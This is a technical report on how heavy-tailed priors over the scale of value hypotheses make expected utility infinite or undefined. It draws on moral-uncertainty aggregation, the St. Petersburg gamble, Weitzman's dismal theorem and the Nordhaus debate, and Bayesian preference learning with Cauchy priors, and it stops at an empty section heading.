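# Heavy-tailed priors over reward magnitude and undefined expected utility

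## Uncertain values, the scale of a utility function, and when an expectation exists

Expected utility is the standard way of ranking actions whose outcomes are uncertain. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the largest total. The total always exists when there are finitely many outcomes, each with finite utility, but it may not when there are infinitely many. If utilities grow as fast as probabilities shrink, the total can be infinite or undefined, and the rule then no longer ranks the actions.

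An agent that is unsure what it should value needs a prior (a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence) over what might matter and how much it might matter. If that prior gives too much weight to very large magnitudes, expected utility is undefined even if every outcome is finite.

### Adding up over value hypotheses

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world, from axiological uncertainty, which concerns the nature and scope of one's own values. Designers of AI systems have a practical reason to care about axiological uncertainty: someone who cannot write down the right objective may prefer a machine that keeps several candidates open. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined "value learners", agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided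 that their designers supply an idea of what counts as evidence about it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, used an assistance game, a model in which a human knows the true reward function and a machine assistant starts with only a probability distribution over candidates. (A reward function plays the part of a utility function in reinforcement learning. It attaches a number to each state or step, and the agent maximises the sum.)

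Call each candidate a value hypothesis. The agent gives hypothesis i a credence cᵢ, and the credences add up to one. If Uᵢ is the utility function that belongs to hypothesis i, the agent scores an action a by

V(a) = c₁·E[U₁ | a] + c₂·E[U₂ | a] + c₃·E[U₃ | a] + …

where E[Uᵢ | a] is the expected utility of a supposing that hypothesis i is correct. Philosophers who apply this rule to moral theories call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that an ordinary reinforcement learner can carry it out, with the credence-weighted sum of the theories' separate scores as its reward.

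In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) imagines an agent with one third of its credence in Kantian deontology, which forbids lying, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which a lie that spares everyone a trivial awkwardness is slightly better than the truth.

| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
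| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The agent should tell the truth, even though it thinks lying is twice as likely to be right as not, because the stakes in the Kantian column are large enough to outweigh the difference in credence.

### What multiplying by a constant changes

Those stakes depend on a choice of units. A utility function represents an agent's preferences only up to a positive affine transformation, so an agent with that function alone makes the same choices if a constant is added to every utility or every utility is multiplied by the same positive number. In the weighted sum, adding a constant to one function still does not affect the choice, since it changes the score of every action by the same amount. Multiplying one function by a positive number can affect the choice, because it changes how much that function counts relative to the others.

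Dividing the Kantian column by 100 gives truth-telling a score of 0.1 and lying a score of −1, so Kantian deontology still ranks the two actions in the same order and with the same relative strength. But the weighted sums become 0.7 for the truth and 1 for the lie, so the agent should now lie, even though the credences and each theory's recommendation are unchanged. The result switches to lying when the multiplier falls below 1/55. Ecoffet and Lehman call the rule "scale-sensitive" for this reason, and note that a theory measured in micro-utils would get undue weight beside one measured in utils, because its numbers would be a million times larger.

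Each value hypothesis can be written as U = s·r, where r fixes the content of the hypothesis and the positive factor s, its scale, fixes its magnitude relative to the others. The credence c and the scale s enter the sum only as a product, so halving c and doubling s leaves every score unchanged. Unlike the credence, which cannot exceed one, the scale has no upper bound.

A prior over utility functions is therefore also a prior over relative scale, whether or not its designer intended it. In the model of Turner and colleagues, for example, every assignment of real numbers to the states of the environment is a candidate reward function. A reward function and the same function multiplied by ten are different candidates, so the distribution has to spread its probability over both.

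Researchers disagree about whether two value hypotheses have a true relative scale. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that utilitarianism and deontology may be "fundamentally incomparable". MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, whose version of the rule Baker examines, hold that many moral theories share one theory-neutral scale. An agent that computes V(a) in effect assumes that a true relative scale exists, since it cannot do the addition until each hypothesis has a definite s.

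### Finite, infinite and undefined expectations

To say exactly when an expectation exists, split the uncertain quantity X into two non-negative pieces. The positive part X⁺ equals X where X is above zero and is zero elsewhere. The negative part X⁻ equals −X where X is below zero and is zero elsewhere. Then

E[X] = E[X⁺] − E[X⁻]

provided that at least one of the terms on the right is finite. If both are finite, so is the expectation. If just one of them diverges, the expectation is infinite, with a plus or a minus sign. If both diverge, the formula asks for infinity minus infinity and the expectation is undefined.

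Coin games show all of these cases. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and a player flips it until the first heads, winning 2^n if that comes on flip n. The probability of stopping at flip n is 2·3^(−n), so the expected prize is the sum of 2·(2/3)^n over all n, which is 4. The expectation is finite even though the prizes have no upper limit.

If the coin is fair, the player stops at flip n with probability 2^(−n), and the game is the St. Petersburg gamble. Each possible prize contributes 2^n · 2^(−n) = 1 to the expectation, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite even though every prize is finite and the player is certain to receive one. If the house stopped the game after 40 flips and paid nothing to a player who had seen no heads, the expectation would be 40 and the top prize about 1.1 trillion. Each additional flip allowed would raise the expectation by 1.

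An infinite expectation is already enough to make comparison fail. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on these problems, compares the St. Petersburg gamble with a version that pays 2^n − 1. The second game is worse however the coin falls, but its expectation is also infinite, so expected utility does not rank the first game higher.

The expectation becomes undefined if the player flips one more fair coin at the end to decide whether to receive 2^n or pay it. Each gain of 2^n then contributes +1/2 to the sum and each loss contributes −1/2, so the gains add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity. The total depends on how the terms are paired. Cancelling each gain of 2^n against the loss of 2^n gives zero. Cancelling the gain of 4 against the loss of 2, the gain of 8 against the loss of 4, and so on, uses up every loss but leaves the gain of 2, so the total is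 1/2. Other pairings give other totals, and nothing in the probabilities or the prizes favours one order of addition.

Credences over value hypotheses can produce the same results without a coin. Let hypothesis i have credence 2^(−i) and scale 2^i, and take an action with r = 1 under every hypothesis. Its expected utility is finite under each hypothesis, but the credence-weighted sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges. If the action instead has r = 1 under the odd-numbered hypotheses and r = −1 under the even-numbered ones, the positive and negative parts of the sum both diverge, so V(a) is undefined.

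Baker describes a more direct case, in which an agent has some credence in a moral theory on which an option is infinitely good and some in another on which it is infinitely bad. The expectation of that option is then undefined. The coin games and the sequence of growing scales show that excluding infinite stakes would not be enough to avoid the problem.

A utility function is integrable under a given prior if its expected absolute value is finite, or equivalently, if its positive and negative parts both have finite expectations. Much of the theory of acting under uncertain values assumes something like this. London and Mohseni require that an agent's present valuation of an act equal its expected valuation after more careful thought, which is meaningless if that expectation does not exist. Turner and colleagues ensure that expectations exist in several of their results by assuming distributions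 with bounded support, meaning that no reward function assigns a number beyond some fixed limit.

### Heavy tails

Boundedness is more than integrability requires, as the biased coin showed. What counts is how fast the probability of large values falls away. The tail of a distribution is the function P(s exceeds t) for large t, and in this report a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Many heavy tails are, roughly, powers of t:

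P(s exceeds t) ≈ t^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its tail curve. Beyond t = 1, the area under t^(−α) is 1/(α − 1) if α > 1 and infinite otherwise. So the mean is infinite exactly when α ≤ 1.

A heavy-tailed distribution can have a finite or an infinite mean. In the St. Petersburg gamble, doubling the prize halves the chance of winning at least that much, so α = 1, which is on the boundary. With the biased coin, each doubling divides the chance by three, so α is about 1.58. The tail is still heavy by the definition above, but the mean is finite. The lognormal distribution (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve) is also heavy-tailed, but the quantity and all its powers have finite means.

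### Fanaticism is a separate problem

Even when an expectation exists, almost all of its value can come from a hypothesis that the agent considers very unlikely. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.999999 to a hypothesis on which action a scores 1 and action b scores 0, and the remaining one in a million to a hypothesis on which a scores 0 and b scores 10⁹. Then V(a) is just under 1 and V(b) is 1,000. Both expectations are finite, but the hypothesis that the agent considers almost certainly false determines which is higher.

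This is called fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the general principle that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain. He also gives a negative form, in which a tiny chance of some great enough finite loss is worse than a given certain loss. This report calls a decision rule, or a value hypothesis under that rule, fanatical when a tiny credence in enormous stakes determines the choice.

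Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use the word "recklessness" for nearly the same property. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper bound. If value is unbounded, then for any payoff x and positive probability p there is a payoff y worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so p times the value of y exceeds the value of x. This argument needs only prospects with finitely many outcomes, and Beckstead and Thomas set St. Petersburg gambles aside at that stage as a further difficulty.

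Unbounded utility makes an expected-utility maximiser fanatical whatever its prior. Expected utility diverges only if the utility function is unbounded and the prior has a heavy enough tail. An agent with unbounded utility and a thin-tailed prior has a finite expected utility for each action, but may still face offers it would be fanatical to accept.

People also disagree about whether fanaticism is a fault. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding it creates other problems, for instance rankings that depend on remote events that no action affects. Baker finds the implications of fanaticism absurd. Someone who agrees with Wilkinson can accept the ranking that finite expectations give, even when it is fanatical. This defence doesn't help when an expectation is undefined, because it then gives no ranking to accept.

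### Two places where magnitude enters

Enormous utilities can come from the world or from the value function. In U = s·r, the content r depends on what the world contains, such as the number of people who live good lives. If the world contains far more of what the agent values than it appears to, r is very large. In Pascal's mugging, the standard illustration, a stranger promises to produce an astronomical quantity of value in return for a wallet, and the agent cannot give his story a probability of exactly zero. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers large utilities that come from the world. He finds that, under his assumptions about the agent's beliefs, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

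The scale s may also be very large when the facts are ordinary. Baker discusses "amplifications" of a moral theory, which give all the same verdicts and explanations but make the stakes k times higher. The weighted sum is the same whether a trillion lives count for one unit each or a single life counts for a trillion.

The grounds for doubt differ. The mugger's story has a much better rival, that he is lying, which is supported by what the agent knows about the world. Baker argues that an amplification has no such disadvantage, since it fits the same moral judgements as the original theory and is about equally simple. Its simplicity is open to question, because under a precise measure such as Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object), specifying k may add to the theory's complexity. If it adds very little, nothing else on Baker's list counts against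 a large k.

Limiting one source of magnitude does not necessarily limit the other. Suppose a designer caps r at 1, however many people or planets are at stake. If the prior over s follows a power law with α ≤ 1, independently of r, any action for which r is certain to be at least 1/2 still has an infinite expectation.

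## Priors on scale whose mean is infinite

The Pareto distribution is the simplest prior with a power-law tail. Suppose the scale s in U = s·r is at least 1, and

P(s exceeds t) = t^(−α) for every t ≥ 1.

The area under this curve from 0 to 1 is 1, because s is never below 1. Adding the area beyond 1 gives a mean of α/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and an infinite mean when α is 1 or less. The mean is 2 at α = 2, 11 at α = 1.1 and 101 at α = 1.01.

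An infinite mean gives no idea of how large s has to be before the tail matters. For that, choose a cap T and treat any scale above T as if it were T. The capped mean, E[min(s, T)], is the area under the same curve as far as T:

1 + ln T at α = 1
2√T − 1 at α = 1/2

The capped mean grows without limit at both α = 1 and α = 1/2, but much faster at α = 1/2. At α = 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the capped mean. At α = 1/2, each hundredfold increase in the cap makes the capped mean about ten times larger. At α = 2, the capped mean is 2 − 1/T, so a cap of 100 already gives 1.99, close to the limit of 2.

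### A one-in-a-million hypothesis

Suppose an agent gives credence 0.999999 to hypothesis A, which has scale 1, and credence 10^(−6) to hypothesis B, whose scale s has a Pareto prior. B resembles the theory that Baker treats as the moral counterpart of Pascal's mugger. Both involve extremely high stakes, but B doesn't fix their size. Action a has r = 1 under A and r = 0 under B, and action b has the reverse. Then V(a) = 0.999999 and V(b) = 10^(−6)·E[s].

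If α ≤ 1 and there is no cap, V(b) is infinite and the agent chooses b. With a cap, V(b) takes these values:

| Cap T | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.000002 | 0.000015 | 0.002 |
| 10^12 | 0.000002 | 0.000029 | 2 |
| 10^80 | 0.000002 | 0.00019 | 2 × 10^34 |
| No cap | 0.000002 | infinite | infinite |

At α = 1, V(b) reaches 1 only when the cap is near e^(10^6), a number with about 434,000 digits. Even a cap of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, gives B less than a thousandth of A's weight. At α = 1/2, V(b) reaches 1 with a cap of about 2.5 × 10^11. The expectation diverges in both cases, but an agent that ignored scales above 10^80 would choose a when α = 1 and b when α = 1/2.

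B can also dominate when the mean of its scale s is finite. Suppose s is lognormal, with its base-10 logarithm normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The agent then thinks it about 68% likely that B's scale is within a factor of a thousand of A's. The mean of s is about 2.3 × 10^10, so V(b) is about 23,000.

Divergence and practical dominance are therefore different properties. If an agent sums over the whole tail, only divergence matters at α = 1, however remote a scale like e^(10^6) is. The growth rate of the capped mean matters instead if the agent considers only a finite range of scales, and it should be measured over that range.

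### Only relative scale does harm

Uncertainty about scale is harmless if it affects every hypothesis equally. Suppose each Uᵢ contains the same unknown factor z, which is independent of which hypothesis is correct and of everything the actions bring about. Then

V(a) = E[z]·(c₁·s₁·E[r₁ | a] + c₂·s₂·E[r₂ | a] + …)

If E[z] is finite, it multiplies every score by the same number, so it does not change the ranking. If E[z] is infinite, the formula no longer gives a usable ranking. But the same action has the highest score whatever the value of z, so the agent can set z to 1 and rank actions by the sum in brackets. An agent unsure whether everything matters a little or enormously has no reason to act differently in the two cases.

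Separate factors do not cancel in this way. If the scales of A and B are drawn independently from the same Pareto prior with tail index α, the ratio of B's scale to A's exceeds t with probability t^(−α)/2 for any t ≥ 1, so the ratio has the same tail index as the scales. By symmetry, so does the ratio of A's scale to B's. When α ≤ 1, both ratios have infinite means, so the expected scale of each hypothesis relative to the other is infinite.

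This also assumes that z is independent of which hypothesis is correct. If z tends to be larger when B is correct, the factor is not common to both hypotheses, and part of it belongs in B's relative scale.

### The verdict can depend on the unit

The A/B example used A's units, giving A a scale of 1 and B a scale of s. The agent could equally well have given B a scale of 1 and A a scale of 1/s. Both descriptions give the same ratio of scales in every possible case, but they can lead to opposite choices.

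At α = 1, E[s] is infinite, but the mean of 1/s is the integral of t^(−1)·t^(−2) from 1 to infinity, which is 1/2. When reward is measured in A's units, B therefore has infinite weight and the agent chooses b. When it is measured in B's units, A has a weight of about 0.5 and B a weight of 10^(−6), a ratio of about 500,000 to one, so the agent chooses a.

Moving from A's units to B's divides both utility functions by s. For any particular s, this doesn't change which action is best. But V(a) adds up over many possible values of s, and dividing by s changes how much each one counts. Relative to the case s = 1, the case s = 10^12 counts a trillion times less in B's units than in A's.

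The effect can also occur when the mean is finite. If the two conventions always agreed, E[s]·E[1/s] would equal 1. For a Pareto scale, this product is α²/(α² − 1), which is 4/3 at α = 2, about 5.8 at α = 1.1, and infinite at α = 1. For the lognormal scale described above, the product is about 5 × 10^20. With that scale, B outweighs A by about 23,000 to one in A's units, but A outweighs B by more than 10^16 to one in B's units.

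With the Pareto prior at α = 1, using B's units gives a finite answer, but with the half-Cauchy prior neither hypothesis's units do. The half-Cauchy density is 2/(π(1 + s²)) for s above zero, and for large t the chance that s exceeds t is about 2/(πt), so the tail index is 1 and E[s] is infinite. Since 1/s has the same distribution as s, E[1/s] is infinite too. Whichever hypothesis sets the unit, the other therefore has infinite weight. The Pareto prior avoided this because it excluded scales below 1, and so excluded the possibility that A matters vastly more than B. An agent that wants a stable verdict needs a principled way to choose the unit, which methods of normalising value hypotheses are meant to provide.

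### Why such priors look reasonable

A prior chosen for other reasons can turn out to have an infinite mean. The half-Cauchy, for example, is a common default in Bayesian statistics for scale parameters, such as the standard deviation of a group of effects. It puts most of its probability on moderate values without ruling out very large ones. The full Cauchy, which is the half-Cauchy with a random sign, has a similar appeal. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, recount that Gelman and colleagues recommended it in 2008 as a default prior for regression coefficients because its heavy tails avoid shrinking large coefficients too much.

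The Cauchy distribution has no mean, but a statistician can summarise results in other ways. Gelman and colleagues, for example, reported posterior modes, the most probable values of the coefficients after updating on the data. An expected-utility maximiser, however, needs the mean of s to calculate V(a). Ghosh and colleagues found that Cauchy priors could produce extremely large coefficients, even where the posterior means existed, in datasets where some combination of the predictors sorts the outcomes perfectly. They recommend lighter tails, such as those of a normal distribution, for these datasets.

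The log-uniform prior has a more principled motivation. Its density is proportional to 1/s, so it gives the same weight to the range from 1 to 10 as to the range from 10 to 100. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) explains that if the action taken in any decision problem should not depend on the unit of measurement, the prior density must be proportional to s^(−k) for some number k. The log-uniform prior is the case k = 1. This scale invariance looks like the right requirement for value hypotheses, given the trouble that units cause for them.

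Every prior of this form is improper: its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. With k = 1, infinitely many factors of ten receive equal weight. To get a proper prior, the agent has to cut off the range, say at 1/L and L. The mean is then (L − 1/L)/(2 ln L), which grows almost as fast as L. If B's scale in the earlier example has this prior, B outweighs A in A's units once L passes about 35 million. Because the range is symmetric, E[1/s] is just as large, so A still easily outweighs B in B's units. Scale invariance does not determine L, and any cut-off breaks the invariance.

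A prior formed by thinking in orders of magnitude can also have an infinite mean. Suppose an agent is sure that s is at least 1, and its prior on ln s is exponential with mean 1/α. Then s has a Pareto distribution with tail index α, even though the prior looks cautious and thin-tailed. So E[s] is infinite whenever the expected value of ln s is 1 or more, which is only 0.43 orders of magnitude. For example, an agent that expects B's scale to be half an order of magnitude above its minimum has α of about 0.87 and an infinite mean.

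Nor would an agent easily notice that it was on the wrong side of the line. A Pareto prior with α = 1 gives a scale above a million a probability of 1 in a million, and one with α = 1.01 gives it 0.87 in a million. The first mean is infinite and the second is 101. (If the agent is unsure which α is right, any credence in the first prior makes the overall mean infinite.)

### Uncertain signs and unstable averages

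So far B has been certain to favour b. Suppose instead that, if B is correct, b has r = 1 with probability p and r = −1 with probability 1 − p, independently of s. When E[s] is finite, the expected utility of b under B is (2p − 1)·E[s], which has a small positive coefficient if p is slightly above 1/2. When E[s] is infinite, the positive part, p·E[s], and the negative part, (1 − p)·E[s], both diverge for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the expectation is undefined even if the agent is 99.9% sure that b is good under B. The expected utility of a under B is also undefined if B leaves any doubt about whether a is good or bad.

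This result depends partly on the independence assumption. If b could be bad only at scales below some fixed limit, the negative part would be finite and the expectation would be plus infinity.

An agent might estimate V(a) by drawing many value hypotheses from its prior and averaging the action's utility under each. If the utility is integrable, the average converges to the expectation as the number of draws grows, by the law of large numbers. If it is not integrable, the average may not converge. For example, a half-Cauchy scale multiplied by a fair random sign is a Cauchy variable, and the average of n independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so an estimate from a million samples is no more stable than an estimate from one.

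A Pareto scale with α = 1/2 behaves even worse. The largest of n draws is typically about 2n², which alone adds about 2n to the average, so the estimate grows as more samples are taken. If the signs are random, a few enormous draws mostly determine the sign of the estimate, and a second run may reverse the ranking of the actions. Each run still returns a finite number, so the agent gets no warning that the quantity it is estimating does not exist.

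The problem is even harder to detect when it comes from a rare hypothesis. If the agent samples 100,000 hypotheses from the A/B prior, there is about a 90% chance that B never comes up. In that case, the agent acts on A alone and its estimates look stable.

### Unknown variance in economics

Economists ran into infinite expectations of this kind when studying how people should value future consumption. A standard model uses utility with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the loss grows exponentially as ln c falls.

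John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) showed that the existence of expected utility in this model is "fragile". If ln c is normal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite, because the tails of a normal distribution shrink faster than any exponential. If the variance is unknown and the agent estimates it from past data, its forecast for ln c is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, each weighted by its posterior probability. In the standard case that mixture is a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of ln c. The loss grows exponentially as ln c falls, so expected utility is minus infinity. *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012) adds that the competing distributions are often impossible to tell apart on econometric grounds.

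Weitzman's "dismal theorem" extends this to a much wider class of distributions. He models consumption growth as a known random shock multiplied by an unknown scale s, which the agent estimates from n past observations, starting from a scale-invariant prior s^(−k). The forecast has a power-law tail with exponent n + k, even if the shock is bounded. Weitzman finds that expected marginal utility, roughly the value today of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption, is infinite however many observations there are. This is because the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, while its effect on marginal utility rises exponentially.

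To get a finite number, he puts a floor under consumption and ties it to a parameter λ, which represents how much a society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. Under the theorem, expected marginal utility goes to infinity as λ grows, for any fixed n and k. If λ is held fixed and n grows as data accumulate, expected marginal utility converges to its true finite value. In practice both n and λ are finite, so expected marginal utility depends on how large λ is relative to n, and nobody has much idea what λ should be.

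The same calculation applies to the scale s of a value hypothesis if the agent's uncertainty is about orders of magnitude. Suppose the agent takes ln s to be normal. If it knows the variance, s is lognormal and has a finite mean. If it instead estimates the variance in the standard way from any finite number of observations, ln s has a Student-t distribution, and E[s] and E[1/s] are both infinite. The tail of s is then heavier than any power law.

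But this may show only when the cap is very high. If ln s has a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, centred on 0 with scale 1, the one-in-a-million hypothesis B outweighs A only once the cap reaches about 10^45. With the Pareto prior at α = 1/2, a cap of 2.5 × 10^11 was enough, even though that prior has a lighter tail in the limit.

### How far the dismal theorem reaches

The main critic was William Nordhaus, another climate economist. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are limited. In a later version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he distinguished weak from strong tail dominance. Under weak dominance, the tail has a large effect on the answer, but the answer converges as more extreme events are included, whereas under strong dominance it never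 converges. The lognormal version of B is a case of weak dominance, and a Pareto scale with α ≤ 1 is a case of strong dominance.

One of Nordhaus's objections is that if the utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). He therefore favors making near-zero consumption extremely bad but not infinitely so. Ñíguez and colleagues likewise note that Geweke's result does not apply if utility is bounded. However, they keep CRRA utility and change the distribution of log consumption to a normal density multiplied by a polynomial. This distribution can match the heavy tails seen in data, but far enough out it shrinks almost as fast as the normal, so expected utility exists.

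Nordhaus also estimated the tail from ten-year changes in output per head for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He fitted a Pareto distribution to the large declines and found an exponent of about 4.2 for the whole sample of disasters and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. In his simplified model, expected marginal utility diverges only if risk aversion, η, is at least one more than the exponent. With an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

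This is reasonable evidence against the kind of heavy tail Nordhaus modelled. But, as he points out, his model puts the power law on the level of consumption, while Weitzman's puts it on the logarithm. A power law in the logarithm has a far heavier tail, and a few decades of declines that all stopped well short of zero cannot rule it out. There is no record of past disasters from which to estimate the scale of a value hypothesis.

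Another objection is that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss need not affect a decision if none of the available actions changes the tail. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids too large to stop. Likewise, if actions a and b do equally well under value hypothesis B at every scale, B's infinite weight gives no reason to prefer either, and A can settle the choice. This objection does not help when the actions differ under B, as they did in the original example.

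Finally, Nordhaus proposed cutting off the uncertain quantity at a defensible limit. He used Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet by more than about 12 °C, which would remove the divergence. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a reply to the first version of that critique, Weitzman (2009) had already argued that even if the temperature response to greenhouse gases had an upper limit, the loss of welfare would be bounded only by something like the value of civilisation. He also argued that removing the infinity leaves a finite number that depends heavily on how the tail was thinned. In a later symposium with Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about these basic ideas than about the mathematics he had used to express them.

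The A/B example supports his claim at α = 1/2. B has a weight of 0.2 with a cap of 10^10, so the agent chooses a, but raising the cap to 10^12 increases the weight to 2, and the agent chooses b. Deleting scales above the cap, instead of treating them as equal to it, roughly halves B's weight in each case. At α = 1, the agent would choose a under any cap that anyone is likely to propose.

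## What preference data do to the tail

The forecaster in Weitzman's model learned from past observations and still faced an infinite expectation. An agent unsure of its values can also collect evidence, usually by recording which of two outcomes people choose. Whether these choices make a value hypothesis's infinite expected scale finite depends mostly on whether any of them go against that hypothesis.

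Such choices are usually modeled with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a person's values have content r and scale s. The person picks A over B with probability σ(s·d), where d = r(A) − r(B) is the difference in content and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. When s·d is 0, both choices are equally likely. When it is 2, the person picks A about 88% of the time, and when it is 10, they pick B only about once in 22,000 choices. A larger scale therefore makes choices more consistent, and we can infer scale from the choices only by how consistent they are.

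### Unanimous and contrary choices

Suppose a person makes n choices and always picks the option that the hypothesis ranks higher. Each choice contributes a factor σ(s·d) with d above zero, which lies between 1/2 and 1. The likelihood, the probability of all n choices given s, is the product of these factors, so it lies between 2^(−n) and 1 for every s. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the average likelihood under the prior, which lies between the same limits. The posterior probability that s exceeds t is therefore between 2^(−n) and 2^n times the prior probability. These bounds do not depend on t, so the tail index does not change and a mean that was infinite stays infinite.

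Unanimous choices add weight to the tail. With the Pareto prior at α = 1 and ten unanimous choices, each with d = 1, the likelihood averages about 0.43 over the prior and is almost 1 at very large scales. The posterior probability of a very large scale is therefore about 2.3 times the prior probability. For example, the chance that s exceeds a million rises from 1 in a million to about 2.3 in a million.

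A single contrary choice has a much stronger effect. If the person picks the option that the hypothesis ranks lower, the likelihood gains a factor σ(−s·d), which is less than e^(−s·d). Since s·e^(−s·d) never exceeds 1/(e·d), the posterior mean of s is finite whatever the prior. How large it is depends on how close the two options were. If the agent sees only one choice, and that choice is contrary, the posterior means under two Pareto priors are:

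| Difference in content, d | α = 1 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10^(−6) | 13.7 | 1,070 |
| 10^(−12) | 27.5 | 1.07 million |

With α = 1/2 and d = 10^(−12), the mean is large enough to give the one-in-a-million hypothesis B about as much weight as A, if B's credence stays the same. A contrary choice between nearly equal options is weak evidence against a large scale, because even someone with strong values would often get such a choice wrong.

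Picking the worse option is stronger evidence against a large scale when the two options are very different, but if the true scale is large, people hardly ever do this. If the scale is near T, a designer who wants a fair chance of seeing someone pick the worse option has to find two outcomes whose contents differ by about 1/T. With that difference, the person picks the worse one about 27% of the time.

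The choices also change the agent's credence in each hypothesis, but only by a finite factor. Suppose people make 100 choices that A predicts almost perfectly and that B treats as coin flips. Each choice roughly halves the odds of B against A, so together they divide the odds by about 10^30. But if B's expected scale is infinite, its credence times its scale is still infinite. A hypothesis that is indifferent among all the options people choose between never meets a contrary choice. (For priors based on algorithmic complexity, de Blanc's divergence likewise survives a finite number of observations.)

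### When the content is uncertain too

So far the agent has known r and been unsure only about s, but more often it is unsure about both. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as lives saved and money spent, with unknown weights. The Bradley–Terry model is then a form of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a logistic regression coefficient exists, in the sense that its positive and negative parts are both finite, if and only if its predictor is not a solitary separator. A predictor is a solitary separator if it is never negative when the outcome is 1 and never positive when the outcome is 0, or the reverse. As with unanimous choices, the coefficient of a solitary separator can grow without limit in one direction without making any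 observed outcome less likely, so the posterior keeps the Cauchy tail in that direction.

A solitary separator has to separate the two groups without help from the intercept, the constant term in the regression. In one of the paper's examples, every infected person is older than 25 and every uninfected person is younger, so age and the intercept together sort the groups perfectly. Age is positive for everyone, so it is not a solitary separator, but age minus 25 would be.

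Their example with 100 observations shows how much depends on this. The predictor takes only the values 0 and 1:

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Predictor 1 | 0 | 50 |

The predictor is never negative when the outcome is 1 and is always 0 when the outcome is 0, so it is a solitary separator and its coefficient has no posterior mean. Statisticians often centre a predictor by subtracting its average, which here is 0.5. The values become −0.5 and 0.5, and 25 of the observations with outcome 1 now have a negative value. The predictor is then no longer a solitary separator, and its coefficient has a posterior mean.

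Centring changes which quantities have independent priors, but not the data or the range of predictions the model can make. Before centring, the coefficient can grow while the intercept stays near zero, which keeps the odds even in the group with predictor 0. After centring, that group has a predictor of −0.5, so the intercept has to grow half as fast as the coefficient to keep the odds even. Two independent Cauchy quantities are much less likely to be very large together than one is alone, and this is enough to make the mean finite. Whether the mean is finite therefore depends on how the predictor is coded, just as the answer depended earlier on the choice between A's units and B's.

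A joint prior can remove this protection. The multivariate Cauchy distribution also gives each coefficient a Cauchy prior, but it puts less weight near the axes, so several coefficients are more likely to be large together. Ghosh and colleagues prove that under this prior no coefficient has a posterior mean if some combination of predictors separates the outcomes perfectly, and that every coefficient has one if no combination separates them, even allowing ties.

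In their simulations, one dataset of 30 observations had a solitary separator, and the running average of its coefficient was clearly diverging after a million draws. Another dataset of the same size had no solitary separator, although a combination of the predictors sorted the outcomes perfectly. Its means existed, but the running averages converged slowly.

They also analysed a set of heart scans with 22 yes-or-no features, two of which were solitary separators before centring. After centring, the posterior means of those two features' coefficients were 10.0 and 5.6 under Cauchy priors, 3.2 and 1.7 under Student-t priors with 7 degrees of freedom, and 2.7 and 1.4 under normal priors. The Cauchy priors did not predict better. They misclassified 27.3% of 187 test cases, compared with 25.7% for the Student-t priors and 25.1% for the normal priors. On a diabetes dataset without separation,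 the three priors performed almost identically.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest the Student-t with 7 degrees of freedom as an alternative to normal priors when robustness is a concern. They add that any independent Student-t prior with more than one degree of freedom gives finite posterior means, because the prior mean exists and the likelihood never exceeds 1. By the same argument, if the scale s has a finite prior mean, no set of choices can make its posterior mean infinite.

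### From regression to reward learning

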